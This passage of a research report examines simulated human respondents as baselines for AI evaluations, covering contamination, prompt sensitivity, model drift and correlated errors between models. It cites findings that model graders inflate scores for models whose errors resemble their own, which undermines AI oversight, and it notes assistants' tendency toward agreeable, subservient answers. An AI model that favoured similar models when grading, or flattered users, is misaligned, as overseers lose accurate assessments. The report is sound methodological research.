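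Bose also varied the persona. Some prompts had none, some described a warm person who values group harmony, and others described a sceptical person who is comfortable disagreeing. The table shows the results without a persona for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. Each figure for the model is based on 120 to 160 answers per condition.

| Measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
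|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate | about 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | about 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect | about 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk-cost effect | about 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals in the group task | not applicable | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% |

In the conformity task, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the lengths of lines before the model responded. The model never went along with them when the prompt did not name the experiment, but it conformed more than twice as often as people do when the prompt named it. In some of these conforming answers, the model identified the correct line and then chose the wrong one to follow the group.

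Neither of these versions would make a usable baseline. If a tested model conformed in 30% of trials, it would be conforming slightly less than people do. But it would appear to conform 30 points more than people if the evaluator used the simulation whose prompt doesn't name the experiment, and 53 points less with the one that does. On the invented task, the simulating model gives 39.2% when the prompt names the experiment and 0% when it doesn't. The first figure is close to the human rate, so an evaluator who had run only that version could easily have taken it for a successful simulation.

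Bose also ran the conformity task on two of Meta's Llama models. Without a persona, both conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so naming it does not affect every model. With the name and the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook lines but only 3.8% on the invented symbols. We would expect this gap if the model had learned the behaviour together with the famous line task. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes got the symbol task wrong even without group pressure.

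The results for gpt-oss-120B look like acting out, but Bose notes that when a prompt mentions a conformity experiment, the model may instead be treating the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. A test with wrong labels could help to separate these explanations. If the model stopped conforming when the prompt described the line task as an anchoring study, the label would be driving the behaviour. Bose has not yet run this test, nor one that hints at the experiment without naming it.

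The framing task, based on the disease problem, gave a similar result. The framing effect is the share of respondents who choose the certain option when the wording emphasises gains, minus the share who choose it when the wording emphasises losses. It was almost zero unless the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the effect was larger with invented content than with the textbook problem, which is hard to explain by recall of the published figure. The model may have learned the general rule that framing experiments produce a difference, and applied it more freely when it had no specific numbers to copy. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

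In the anchoring task, the prompt gave the model a number and then asked it to estimate a quantity, as in the question about the height of Everest. An index of 0 means the number has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates move fully with it. On general-knowledge questions the index was exactly 0, because the model gave a memorised answer. On questions about invented quantities it was close to 1. Bose notes that copying the number may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. People usually know a little about the quantity and move their estimates part of the way towards the number. Averaging the two unnamed versions gives an index of about 0.48, almost exactly the human figure, even though the model gave a typical human response in neither version.

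The sunk-cost effect is people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. The model did not show this effect in any condition, even when the prompt named it. Every version of the prompt stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less, and the model based its answers on that information. Knowledge of a famous finding is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce it.

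The last task divided respondents into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and asked them to share out points. People tend to favour their own group. The model often refused to allocate points, and the refusal rate depended on the prompt. Naming the study raised refusals for the painter groups and lowered them for groups formed by a coin toss. When the prompt named the study of painter groups, adding either persona cut refusals from 23.8% to 2.5% or less. The remaining answers showed some favouritism, but refusals had removed answers unevenly across conditions, so Bose does not treat the size of the effect as the main result. The analysis software at first counted refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. An evaluator who discards unreadable output could miss such refusals.

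Bose also ran two experiments that failed for other reasons. In a test of whether people return favours, the agreeable persona agreed to a request every time and the disagreeable one almost never, whether or not anyone had done them a favour. The responses reflected the persona instead of the effect that the experiment was supposed to measure. In the other experiment, respondents guessed what share of people agreed with them, and Bose compared their guesses with the actual share in the sample. Because the sample consisted of repeated answers from one model, the answers agreed with each other far more than people's do. This reversed the usual human result that people overestimate how many others share their views.

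PsyAgentBench has a single author, Bose, who ran only the conformity task on more than one model. Bose used one temperature setting and one provider, and did not account statistically for the similarity of repeated answers to the same item. The persona descriptions also nearly tell the model what to do in a conformity test. Nobody has yet shown that stronger models respond to an experiment's name in the same way. Still, naming the experiment made a difference of 83 points, which is far too large to be random error.

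### Known survey results and reworded questions

A model can also draw on published results without being told which study it is taking part in. *It Knew Too Much* examines a World Values Survey question about general trust in other people. The models' answers correlated strongly with the known survey results across language communities. The models also referred explicitly to those results and to the research literature without being asked, which a first-time participant could not do. Small changes to the task design could strengthen the correlation or practically eliminate it. The paper concludes that matching a known result is no evidence that a model will match people on anything new.

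*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that closely match human answers to published questions still do so when the meaning of the questions changes. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had correlated with human ratings at 0.95. The new study changed a few words, or even a single letter, in each of 30 of these scenarios, so that the text looked almost the same but meant something quite different. Four models and 374 people on Prolific then rated scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones.

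| Original scenario and change | People, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The correlation between human and model ratings was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all four models on the original scenarios, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording shifted people's average rating by 2.20 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Centaur's average shifted by 1.25 points, about as much as that of the Llama model it is based on, so its extra training on psychology experiments had not made it noticeably better at this task.

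The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 in people and 0.80 to 0.83 in these two models, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate analysis found that the two models' ratings responded to the rewordings differently from people's. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Schröder and colleagues chose rewordings they expected the models to handle badly, so the results don't show how often current models would make such mistakes.

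The study also doesn't prove that the models had memorised human ratings. They may just have read carelessly and reacted to familiar words such as "elder" and "beard". Either way, an evaluator who checked these models only on the published scenarios would have expected nearly perfect agreement on the new ones.

### Evidence that models go beyond memory

Supporters of simulation can point to GPT-4's accuracy on the unpublished survey experiments in the collection by Ashokkumar and colleagues. Such checks are rare, however. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, and only one had tested a model on new scenarios. That study was an earlier working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, from the same project as the Ashokkumar collection. Testing on unpublished experiments is also better at ruling out recall of the result than recognition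 of the type of experiment, because an unpublished experiment can still use a familiar kind of message or question.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) wrote new materials for *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They asked whether someone has broken a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a customer with a squawking parrot does the opposite. The researchers gave 115 people and four models either published stories like this or new ones with the same structure. They finished collecting the data in January 2025, and none of the models had training data from after May 2024.

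All four models took both a rule's wording and its purpose into account, as people did, in the new stories as well as the published ones. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, although the researchers had expected no difference. Violating the wording raised people's agreement that someone had broken the rule by 2.78 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08 points in the published stories. All four models shifted in the same direction. They could not have copied this shift from published data, because nobody had collected data on the new stories yet.

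This is good evidence that the models can apply what they learned to new cases, at least in this area. It does not show that they would do so in an unfamiliar type of experiment, because the new stories closely resemble the old ones and a model could recognise the type. In a follow-up, four newer models also tracked human judgements, with a typical correlation of 0.91, but the new stories were online by then, so the models may have seen them. An evaluator who publishes a new test faces the same problem with every later model.

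In other experiments, Nunes and colleagues told models how long they had to answer. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to its wording. The instructions did not change how much time the models actually had, so a model that reproduces the human pattern may be repeating a published result or acting out a person in a hurry. The instructions had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which the researchers say raises concerns about memorisation. The other four models changed their answers in ways that matched people only partly or not at all.

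Nunes and colleagues count it in a model's favour if it ignores the time limit, because they want to know whether it understands rules. For an evaluator who needs a human baseline, ignoring the limit is a failure, because the limit has a real effect on people. Even a model that reproduces the effect may do so only because the result is published, which would not help with a new test.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested directly whether models depend on recognising an experiment. They chose two of the 12 studies on their platform, one that simulations reproduce well and one that simulations reproduce badly. The first is a study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people read a story about a company chairman whose decision has a side effect on the environment. In the original study, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect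 was bad, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally when it was good. The second is the trust game.

The researchers rewrote two studies in two ways. One version changed the wording, and the other replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. They ran the original and both rewrites of each study three times on each of four models, for 72 runs in total, and measured agreement with the human conclusions using the Probability Alignment Score (PAS). For Knobe's story, the score fell from 0.968 to 0.924 with new wording and 0.916 without names. For the trust game, it fell from 0.352 to 0.321 with new wording and 0.345 without names. The models' agreement with the human conclusions evidently did not depend on the exact text.

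They then asked two models whether they recognised the studies and could name the authors or the paradigm.

| Model | Recognised Knobe's story | PAS | Recognised the trust game | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Models did not need to recognise an experiment to reproduce its result, since gpt-oss-120B reproduced Knobe's result almost perfectly while identifying the study in only 5% of runs. Recognition was also not enough, because both models usually recognised the trust game but failed to reproduce its result. Liu and colleagues add that memorisation should raise scores across the platform, yet the average score is only 0.397.

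These checks count strongly against the idea that simulations succeed only by recall. But they cover two of the 12 studies, and the recognition test covers only two models. A model may also have learned a finding from its training data without being able to name the source. The rewritten versions kept the structure, quantities and answer options, so a model could still respond to the outline of the experiment. Rewording that preserves the meaning can show that a model doesn't depend on exact phrases, but testing whether it responds to new content requires changing the meaning. When Schröder and colleagues did this while keeping most of the words, the models did much worse.

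Familiarity with an experiment can move a simulation further from human behaviour as well as closer to it. In Bose's conformity results, the prompt that named the experiment moved gpt-oss-120B from 37 points below the human rate to 46 points above it. This casts doubt on another argument by Liu and colleagues, that any leftover effect of exposure would make the simulations look better than they are, so the true gap between models and people could only be wider.

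### How familiarity differs between people and models

In a human sample, only some participants have encountered the paradigm before. Simulated respondents all come from the same model, so if it knows the paradigm, all of them are effectively experienced participants. Prompting the model to play someone who has never heard of Asch's conformity experiments does not remove its knowledge of them. Simulated answers can also differ from those of first-time participants for many reasons besides familiarity, and the answers alone do not show how much each reason contributes.

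Prior knowledge of the experiment is harder to correct for in a simulation than in a human sample, because a simulation has no first-time participants whose results an evaluator could report separately. Asking the model whether it recognises the study is a poor substitute, as gpt-oss-120B's answers about Knobe's story show, and the provider may not disclose what was in the training data.

The direction of the error is also less predictable with a simulation than with people. Chandler and colleagues found in 2015 that repeat participation often weakens effects in people, so an evaluator can often guess that an experienced crowd will understate an effect. In Bose's experiments, naming the study created a framing effect where there had been almost none and pushed conformity far above the human rate. But the anchoring effect disappeared on factual questions when the model knew the correct answers,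 much as crowdworkers who have memorised the answer to the bat-and-ball question no longer get it wrong.

Evaluators can still look for signs of familiarity by writing new materials, running the simulation before publishing them, and comparing the results with those from the textbook version. They can also run each version with and without the paradigm's name, and count refusals separately. If the answers change sharply, the simulated rate depends on the presentation and is not a reliable human baseline. If they stay the same, the rate may still be wrong, as it was when gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect in any version. Evaluators can detect that kind of error only with answers from people who are new to the task.

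## Whether a simulated baseline stays the same over time and across prompts

In Bose's conformity task, naming the experiment in the prompt raised one model's conformity rate from 0% to 83.3%. An evaluator who publishes a single simulated rate therefore needs to know how much it would change under other reasonable choices. Rerunning the prompts is only one of four tests of stability, though supporters of simulated respondents often call them stable because anyone can do it. A baseline can pass one test and fail another.

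| Test | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Model, prompt and settings | Chance in how the model generates text |
| Reword or reorder the prompt | Model, persona and meaning of the question | Wording, language, order and labels of the options |
| Change the agent design | Model and test items | Persona details, instructions, temperature, and the rule that turns output into an answer |
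| Change the simulating model | Prompts and personas | The model or its version |

Even a baseline that passed all four could still be wrong about people.

### Running the same prompt again

Simulations usually give similar answers when the same input is repeated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a language model produce a forecast for each of 6,075 survey responses, three times with the same input. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between survey responses, and about 4% came from differences between repeats. The study then averaged the three forecasts, which reduced the share due to repeats to about 1.4%.

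In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. They used a questionnaire about work and organisational change that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. When they sent each model the profiles of 20 employees twice, ten models returned the same or nearly the same probabilities. For the other four, 89% to 95% of the final answers stayed the same.

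High repeatability can be a fault in a simulation, because people with the same profile often give different answers. In this survey, knowing an employee's profile improved predictions of their answers by only 1.0%, so people who share a profile should vary almost as much as the whole sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined 31 ordinary text-generating models that each answered up to 20 times for the same profile. The typical model's answers had an entropy, a measure of variety, of 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the employees. This is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.4 options for the model and 3.9 for the employees.

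### Rewording and reordering the prompt

The order and labels of the answer options can change a model's answers even though the question means the same. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a large survey by the US Census Bureau. They shuffled the answers and measured how often each model chose whichever one carried the label "A":

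A-bias = P(model chooses A) − 1/k,

where k is the number of options. An unbiased model scores 0, and one that chooses A in 70% of two-option questions scores 0.2. Every model had a substantial bias, and the smaller ones had the strongest.

In the conformity prompt shown earlier, the other seven people choose line C. If the evaluator relabelled the lines so that the wrong answer was A, a model biased towards A would appear to conform more, although the social pressure had not changed. The evaluator could detect this using the control condition, because the model would also choose A more often when nobody else had answered.

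Averaging over many orders of the answer options removes the bias, but in this study it left little useful information. Models without assistant training then spread their answers almost evenly over the options on every question, even when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but only models with more than 70 billion parameters showed signs of moving closer to the census figures. The main tests used no personas, and the newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

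No one appears to have published a similarly broad test on 2026 models, and the evidence from later models is piecemeal. Jang and colleagues reduced the error in their simulations by varying the order and wording, so at least one of the two still affected the results. Liu and colleagues found that rewriting two experiments made little difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier study with the same employee questionnaire, found that language also matters. Simulated answers to an item differed by an average of 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions, on five- or seven-point scales.

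### Changing the agent design

Liu and colleagues compared four agent designs, or ways of setting up a model to act as a person, on the 45 hypotheses in HumanStudy-Bench, adding one layer of description at a time. Telling the model to act as a human participant improved agreement with the human conclusion for 15 hypotheses and reduced it for 15 others. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and eight of the ten models improved. That gain may depend on the choice of studies, since the interval that accounts for this choice includes zero.

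Adding a backstory barely changed average agreement, but it raised agreement for 15 hypotheses and lowered it for 11. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the backstory raised the score on judgement tasks from 0.62 to 0.67 and lowered it on economic games from 0.45 to 0.20. So choosing the most detailed persona because it seems the most realistic could make a baseline for trust or cooperation worse.

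Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simulated people discuss topics such as taxes, and another model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5. Telling both to take a strong stance should have made pairs with opposite views agree less, but with Google's Gemma 3 12B, their agreement rose by 0.20 points. An evaluator who thinks simulated respondents conform too much can't assume that telling them to be firm will correct this.

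Changing only the temperature can determine whether simulated respondents show a correlation. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief that the world is just, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The people's real scores correlated at 0.26. With all other settings fixed, one GPT-3.5 set-up gave correlations of 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

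Researchers also have to choose how to turn a model's output into an answer. Suppose a decision model gives a 40% probability to 1 on a five-point scale and 60% to 5. The expected score is 3.4, which rounds to 3, an answer with zero probability. Taking the most probable answer gives 5. For Jev 1.13, one of the decision models, switching from the rounded expected score to the most probable answer raised an overall score for similarity to the human data from 0.681 to 0.786. That would move it from 27th place to 5th among the 47 text-generating models in the study. Most of the gain came from the least reliable part of the score, but an evaluator who saw both results before choosing a rule could report only the better one.

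Sometimes changing the procedure makes almost no difference, and both versions are wrong. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of generating simulated answers to questions from the World Values Survey. The two gave nearly the same results, but both sets of answers varied much less than real people's, with one keeping only 24% of the spread and the other 23%.

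### How many defensible set-ups there are

A few ordinary choices multiply into hundreds of possible simulations. Cummins combined nine models with either four temperatures or two levels of reasoning effort, for 28 combinations. He then varied how much demographic information the prompt contained and how he divided the questions between prompts, with three options each:

28 × 3 × 3 = 252 set-ups.

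Across the set-ups that produced a usable result, the correlation between the two questionnaires ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The average was 0.21, close to the correlation of 0.26 in human respondents. But a researcher who ran only one set-up could have reported a moderate negative correlation or a strong positive one.

The human figure was also uncertain, because it came from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically missed the human figure by 0.26, so they were about as accurate as a second human sample of about 40 people. A larger human sample would probably have done better. Randomness in the generated text doesn't explain the wide range of simulated correlations. At a temperature of 0, which minimises this randomness, 31 set-ups still covered the whole range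 from −0.40 to 0.78.

Cummins then repeated part of the original silicon-sample study by Argyle and colleagues, which examined how strongly answers to different survey questions were related. In the original simulation, the pattern of these relationships correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. Cummins used 500 of the survey's participants and tried 66 set-ups. Across the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 did not produce enough, for example because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race.

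Choosing the set-up that best matches some human data does not always produce a good match with data from other people. Cummins chose the best set-up on half of the 85 people, where it gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the human data. On the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357. The same method worked much better with the 500 participants, where the match with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. A large human sample therefore helps, but success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. GPT-3.5 with full demographic details and a temperature of 1.5 gave the best match in the second study but did worse than almost three quarters of set-ups in the first.

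### When the simulating model changes

Different models can give different baselines from the same personas, as the four models in the European survey study did. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that researchers must check each combination of model and procedure separately, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it simulates people.

Newer model versions aren't reliably better than older ones at simulating human respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines, using a similarity score that combines five comparisons with the human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between questions. In five lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise, and no newest release scored higher by more than that. The 11 newest models had a median score of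 0.641, against 0.701 for 36 older ones, a difference that just misses conventional statistical significance. The researchers accessed some of the older models through a different service, which may have affected the comparison. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a similar result for three successive versions of Meta's Llama. The newest did worst on two of three measures, and the paper recommends checking every release again.

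These changes matter most when an evaluator tests AI systems year after year, because

change in measured gap = change in tested model's rate − change in baseline rate.

Suppose the tested model conforms in 30% of trials in both years, while an update to the simulating model raises the simulated rate from 5% to 9%. The measured gap shrinks from 25 points to 21, which makes the tested model look more human-like even though neither it nor people changed.

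Recording a dated version name may not prevent this problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator. Its main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model identifier, and concluded that the provider had changed the model without notice. This is an inference from a single case that did not involve simulated respondents. A technical fault that they missed could also have produced the zeros.

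Models can also disappear during a study. Grok 4.1 Fast became unavailable before Liu and colleagues had run the trust game with backstories, so they used Grok 4.3 for that part. Comparing Grok's trust-game results with and without a backstory therefore mixes the effect of the backstory with that of the new model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė lost access to one decision model before finishing their tests. Another began to accept only 32 questions per request, so they had to send the 68-item questionnaire in three parts, but 98% of its answers stayed the same.

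An evaluator can avoid withdrawals and silent updates by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. If the evaluator also saves the software, settings and random seed, the model should give the same numbers years later. But it will also repeat its errors, and the baseline will not reflect changes in people after the training data ends, such as a drop in their willingness to go along with a group.

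Comparing simulated answers with a survey that researchers repeat every year can show whether a baseline has become outdated. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) sets out such a test using surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. The test checks whether the simulated answers follow the real changes and whether they match the survey less closely in years after the training data ends.

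### How human baselines drift

Human baselines also change. Panel members gain experience, as happened with cooperation games on Mechanical Turk, and social attitudes shift. A human result from 2016 may therefore be a poor baseline for a system tested in 2026, even if the original study was done well.

The advantage of a human baseline is that evaluators can measure the drift and estimate how much of it is due to chance. Suppose 37% of 400 first-time participants conform in one year and 33% of another 400 do so two years later. The difference between two independent samples has a margin of error of about

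2 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 400 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 400) ≈ 6.7 percentage points,

so the four-point drop could easily be chance. If the simulated rate rises from 5% to 9% with 10,000 independent answers each time, the margin is only about 0.7 points. The rise is clearly real, but it shows only that the simulation changed. It is no evidence that people did.

The formula for human samples accounts only for sampling error, so the evaluator should recruit both samples the same way and check that the second does not contain more experienced participants.

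### What to record and report

Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what they will use the simulation for, which human data they will compare it with and which feature has to match. They should then list the plausible set-ups and, ideally, preregister them before looking at the main result. A specification curve, which plots the results of all set-ups in order, shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

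For a simulated baseline in an AI evaluation, the report should include:

- **The simulating model:** its exact version name, the provider or service used, and the dates of all runs. A name such as "latest" is not enough, because it can refer to a different model next month.
- **The prompts:** every persona prompt and instruction in full, the language, the order and labels of the options, and how the researcher divided the questions between requests.
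- **The settings:** temperature, reasoning effort, the number of different personas, the number of answers from each, and the rule that turned output into answers.
- **Refusals and unusable answers:** a separate count for each condition and set-up. In Cummins's second study, the number of simulated people with complete answers ranged from 0 to 500, depending on the set-up. Discarding incomplete cases without reporting them would hide this difference, and refusals can also distort a comparison between conditions, as they did in Bose's group task.
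- **All planned set-ups:** the result of each one, including those that failed, and the range across them alongside the margin of error for each.

The range of baselines across set-ups is often more informative than the margin of error. Suppose five planned set-ups give conformity rates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20%, each from 10,000 independent answers. Each margin of error is below one point, but the baseline varies by 18 points. A tested model that conforms in 8% of trials is above the baseline in three set-ups and below it in two, so the evaluator can't say whether it conforms more or less than even simulated people. A tested model that conforms in 30% of trials is above the baseline in all five, but concluding that it conforms more than people would still be wrong if first-time participants conform in 37% of trials.

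Combining several models is another option. Liu and colleagues drew each simulated participant at random from one of ten models, and the mixture agreed with the human conclusions better than nine of the ten models did alone. The average advantage was so small that it depended on which studies were chosen. The baseline also then depends on ten models staying available instead of one.

If the model simulating the respondents disappears or changes during a study, the evaluator should rerun all conditions on the replacement, not only the missing ones. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts at regular intervals also helps, because a sudden shift in the answers would reveal an unannounced update before the evaluator mistakes it for a change in the tested model.

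## When the simulated people and the tested system are both language models

Drawing simulated respondents from several models makes a baseline depend less on any one model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models make, and the tested model may make the same error. If it does, an evaluator who compares the tested model with the baseline will miss a way it differs from real people.

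### How a shared error disappears from the result

Let h be the rate at which people show some behaviour, such as giving in to a wrong majority. The tested model's rate differs from h by s, the error it shares with the simulating model, and by u, which is specific to the tested model. The simulated baseline contains the same s and its own specific error v:

tested model's rate = h + s + u

simulated baseline = h + s + v.

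The evaluator subtracts the baseline from the tested model's rate:

measured gap = (h + s + u) − (h + s + v) = u − v.

The true gap between the tested model and people is s + u. The shared error is part of this gap, but however large the error is, it cancels out of the measured gap.

| Quantity | Formula | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate | h | 37% |
| Shared error | s | −20 points |
| Tested model's rate | h + s + u, with u = 3 | 20% |
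| Simulated baseline | h + s + v, with v = 1 | 18% |
| Measured gap | u − v | +2 points |
| True gap | s + u | −17 points |

The evaluator would report that the model conforms about as much as people do, or slightly more, when it actually conforms far less.

In the earlier invented example, the simulated baseline had a large error that the tested model did not share, which produced a false difference between the model and people. An error shared by both produces a false similarity. This is harder to notice because an evaluator who finds that a model behaves like people has little reason to suspect the baseline.

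Detecting this problem requires human answers, because the models' answers could be the same without it. If the human rate were 19% and the shared error only −2 points, the tested model would still score 20% and the baseline 18%, but the tested model would be within one point of the human rate. Adding more simulating models doesn't solve the problem. Even if their specific errors average out to zero, the measured gap becomes u, which is +3 points in the example, while the true gap is still −17.

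The damage depends on how much of the error is shared. Suppose an evaluator measures many behaviours, that s, u and v vary independently around zero from one behaviour to the next, and that u and v vary equally. Let ρ be the correlation between the tested model's departures from people and the baseline's errors. Then

typical measured gap / typical true gap = √(2(1 − ρ))

correlation between measured and true gaps = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

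| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Typical measured gap, relative to true gap | Correlation with true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, the simulated baseline makes the gaps look larger than they are. At a correlation of 0.9, they look less than half their true size. At 0.5, the measured gaps are the right size on average, so nothing looks wrong, but they don't reliably show which behaviours really differ from people's.

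### Why language models make similar errors

Most tested models and most simulating models are assistants, and assistant training may affect both in the same way. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that assistants tend to be positive and subservient, which can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable or prosocial. In a test of whether a chatbot agrees with its users too readily, that trait would raise both the tested model's score and the simulated baseline. The baseline can also share the tested model's lack of variety. Jang and colleagues found that variety fell with each further stage of assistant training.

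### How often models agree with each other

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice exams to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

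They also tested using a model's answers in place of the answer key. The grading model marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores. Similarly, a simulated baseline hides any errors that the model simulating people shares with the model being tested.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when nine models graded other models' written answers. Graders gave higher grades to models whose answers on a separate multiple-choice test were more similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

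Exam questions have correct answers, and most behavioural tests do not. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, come closer to the baseline problem because they compare models with the full distribution of human answers. Most of their questions ask whether one statement follows from another, which people often dispute. For each question, they treated the shares of 32 models that chose each option as an estimate of the human shares. They then calculated how many randomly drawn human answers would give an equally good estimate:

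equivalent human answers = expected squared error of one human answer / squared error of the 32 models.

On three sets of questions, the 32 models together were as informative as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human answers. The researchers extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would be only as informative as 2.4 to 4.0 human answers. The models answered as themselves, not as simulated people, so personas might change these figures. But the result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which three randomly chosen participants came closer to the true rate than 10,000 simulated respondents from one model.

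Some studies have compared how much models agree with each other and with people. They often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one open model chose the better of two replies to hateful posts. Its average kappa was 0.39 with 11 other models and 0.11 with human experts. The difference was much smaller when the models scored each reply separately, partly because many models gave every reply the same score.

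Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why students were struggling in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other more than two human raters did before discussing their differences. Yet the models' consensus matched the final human diagnosis no better than the best single model did (kappa of 0.57 versus 0.60). An evaluator who gets similar baselines from three simulating models could wrongly conclude from their agreement that the baselines are accurate.

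### Whether another developer's model helps

An evaluator should not use the tested model to simulate people. If the persona prompt had no effect, the gap between the simulated people's rate and the tested system's rate would be zero, whatever real people do. Choosing a model from a different company avoids this extreme case but removes only a small part of the error the two models share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, using the same kind of question as Li and colleagues. The errors of two models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39. For two models from the same developer, the figure was only about 0.05 higher, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k models into a number of independent votes:

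effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kim and colleagues also found that sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard, after accounting for the models' accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models had the most similar errors. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Both studies are from 2025 and can't show whether the trend has continued, but they give no reason to expect newer models to be more independent baselines.

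Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and found that errors were correlated across the two types. Shared training could explain this, but so could unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't separate these causes.

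### Shared and separate errors in role-play

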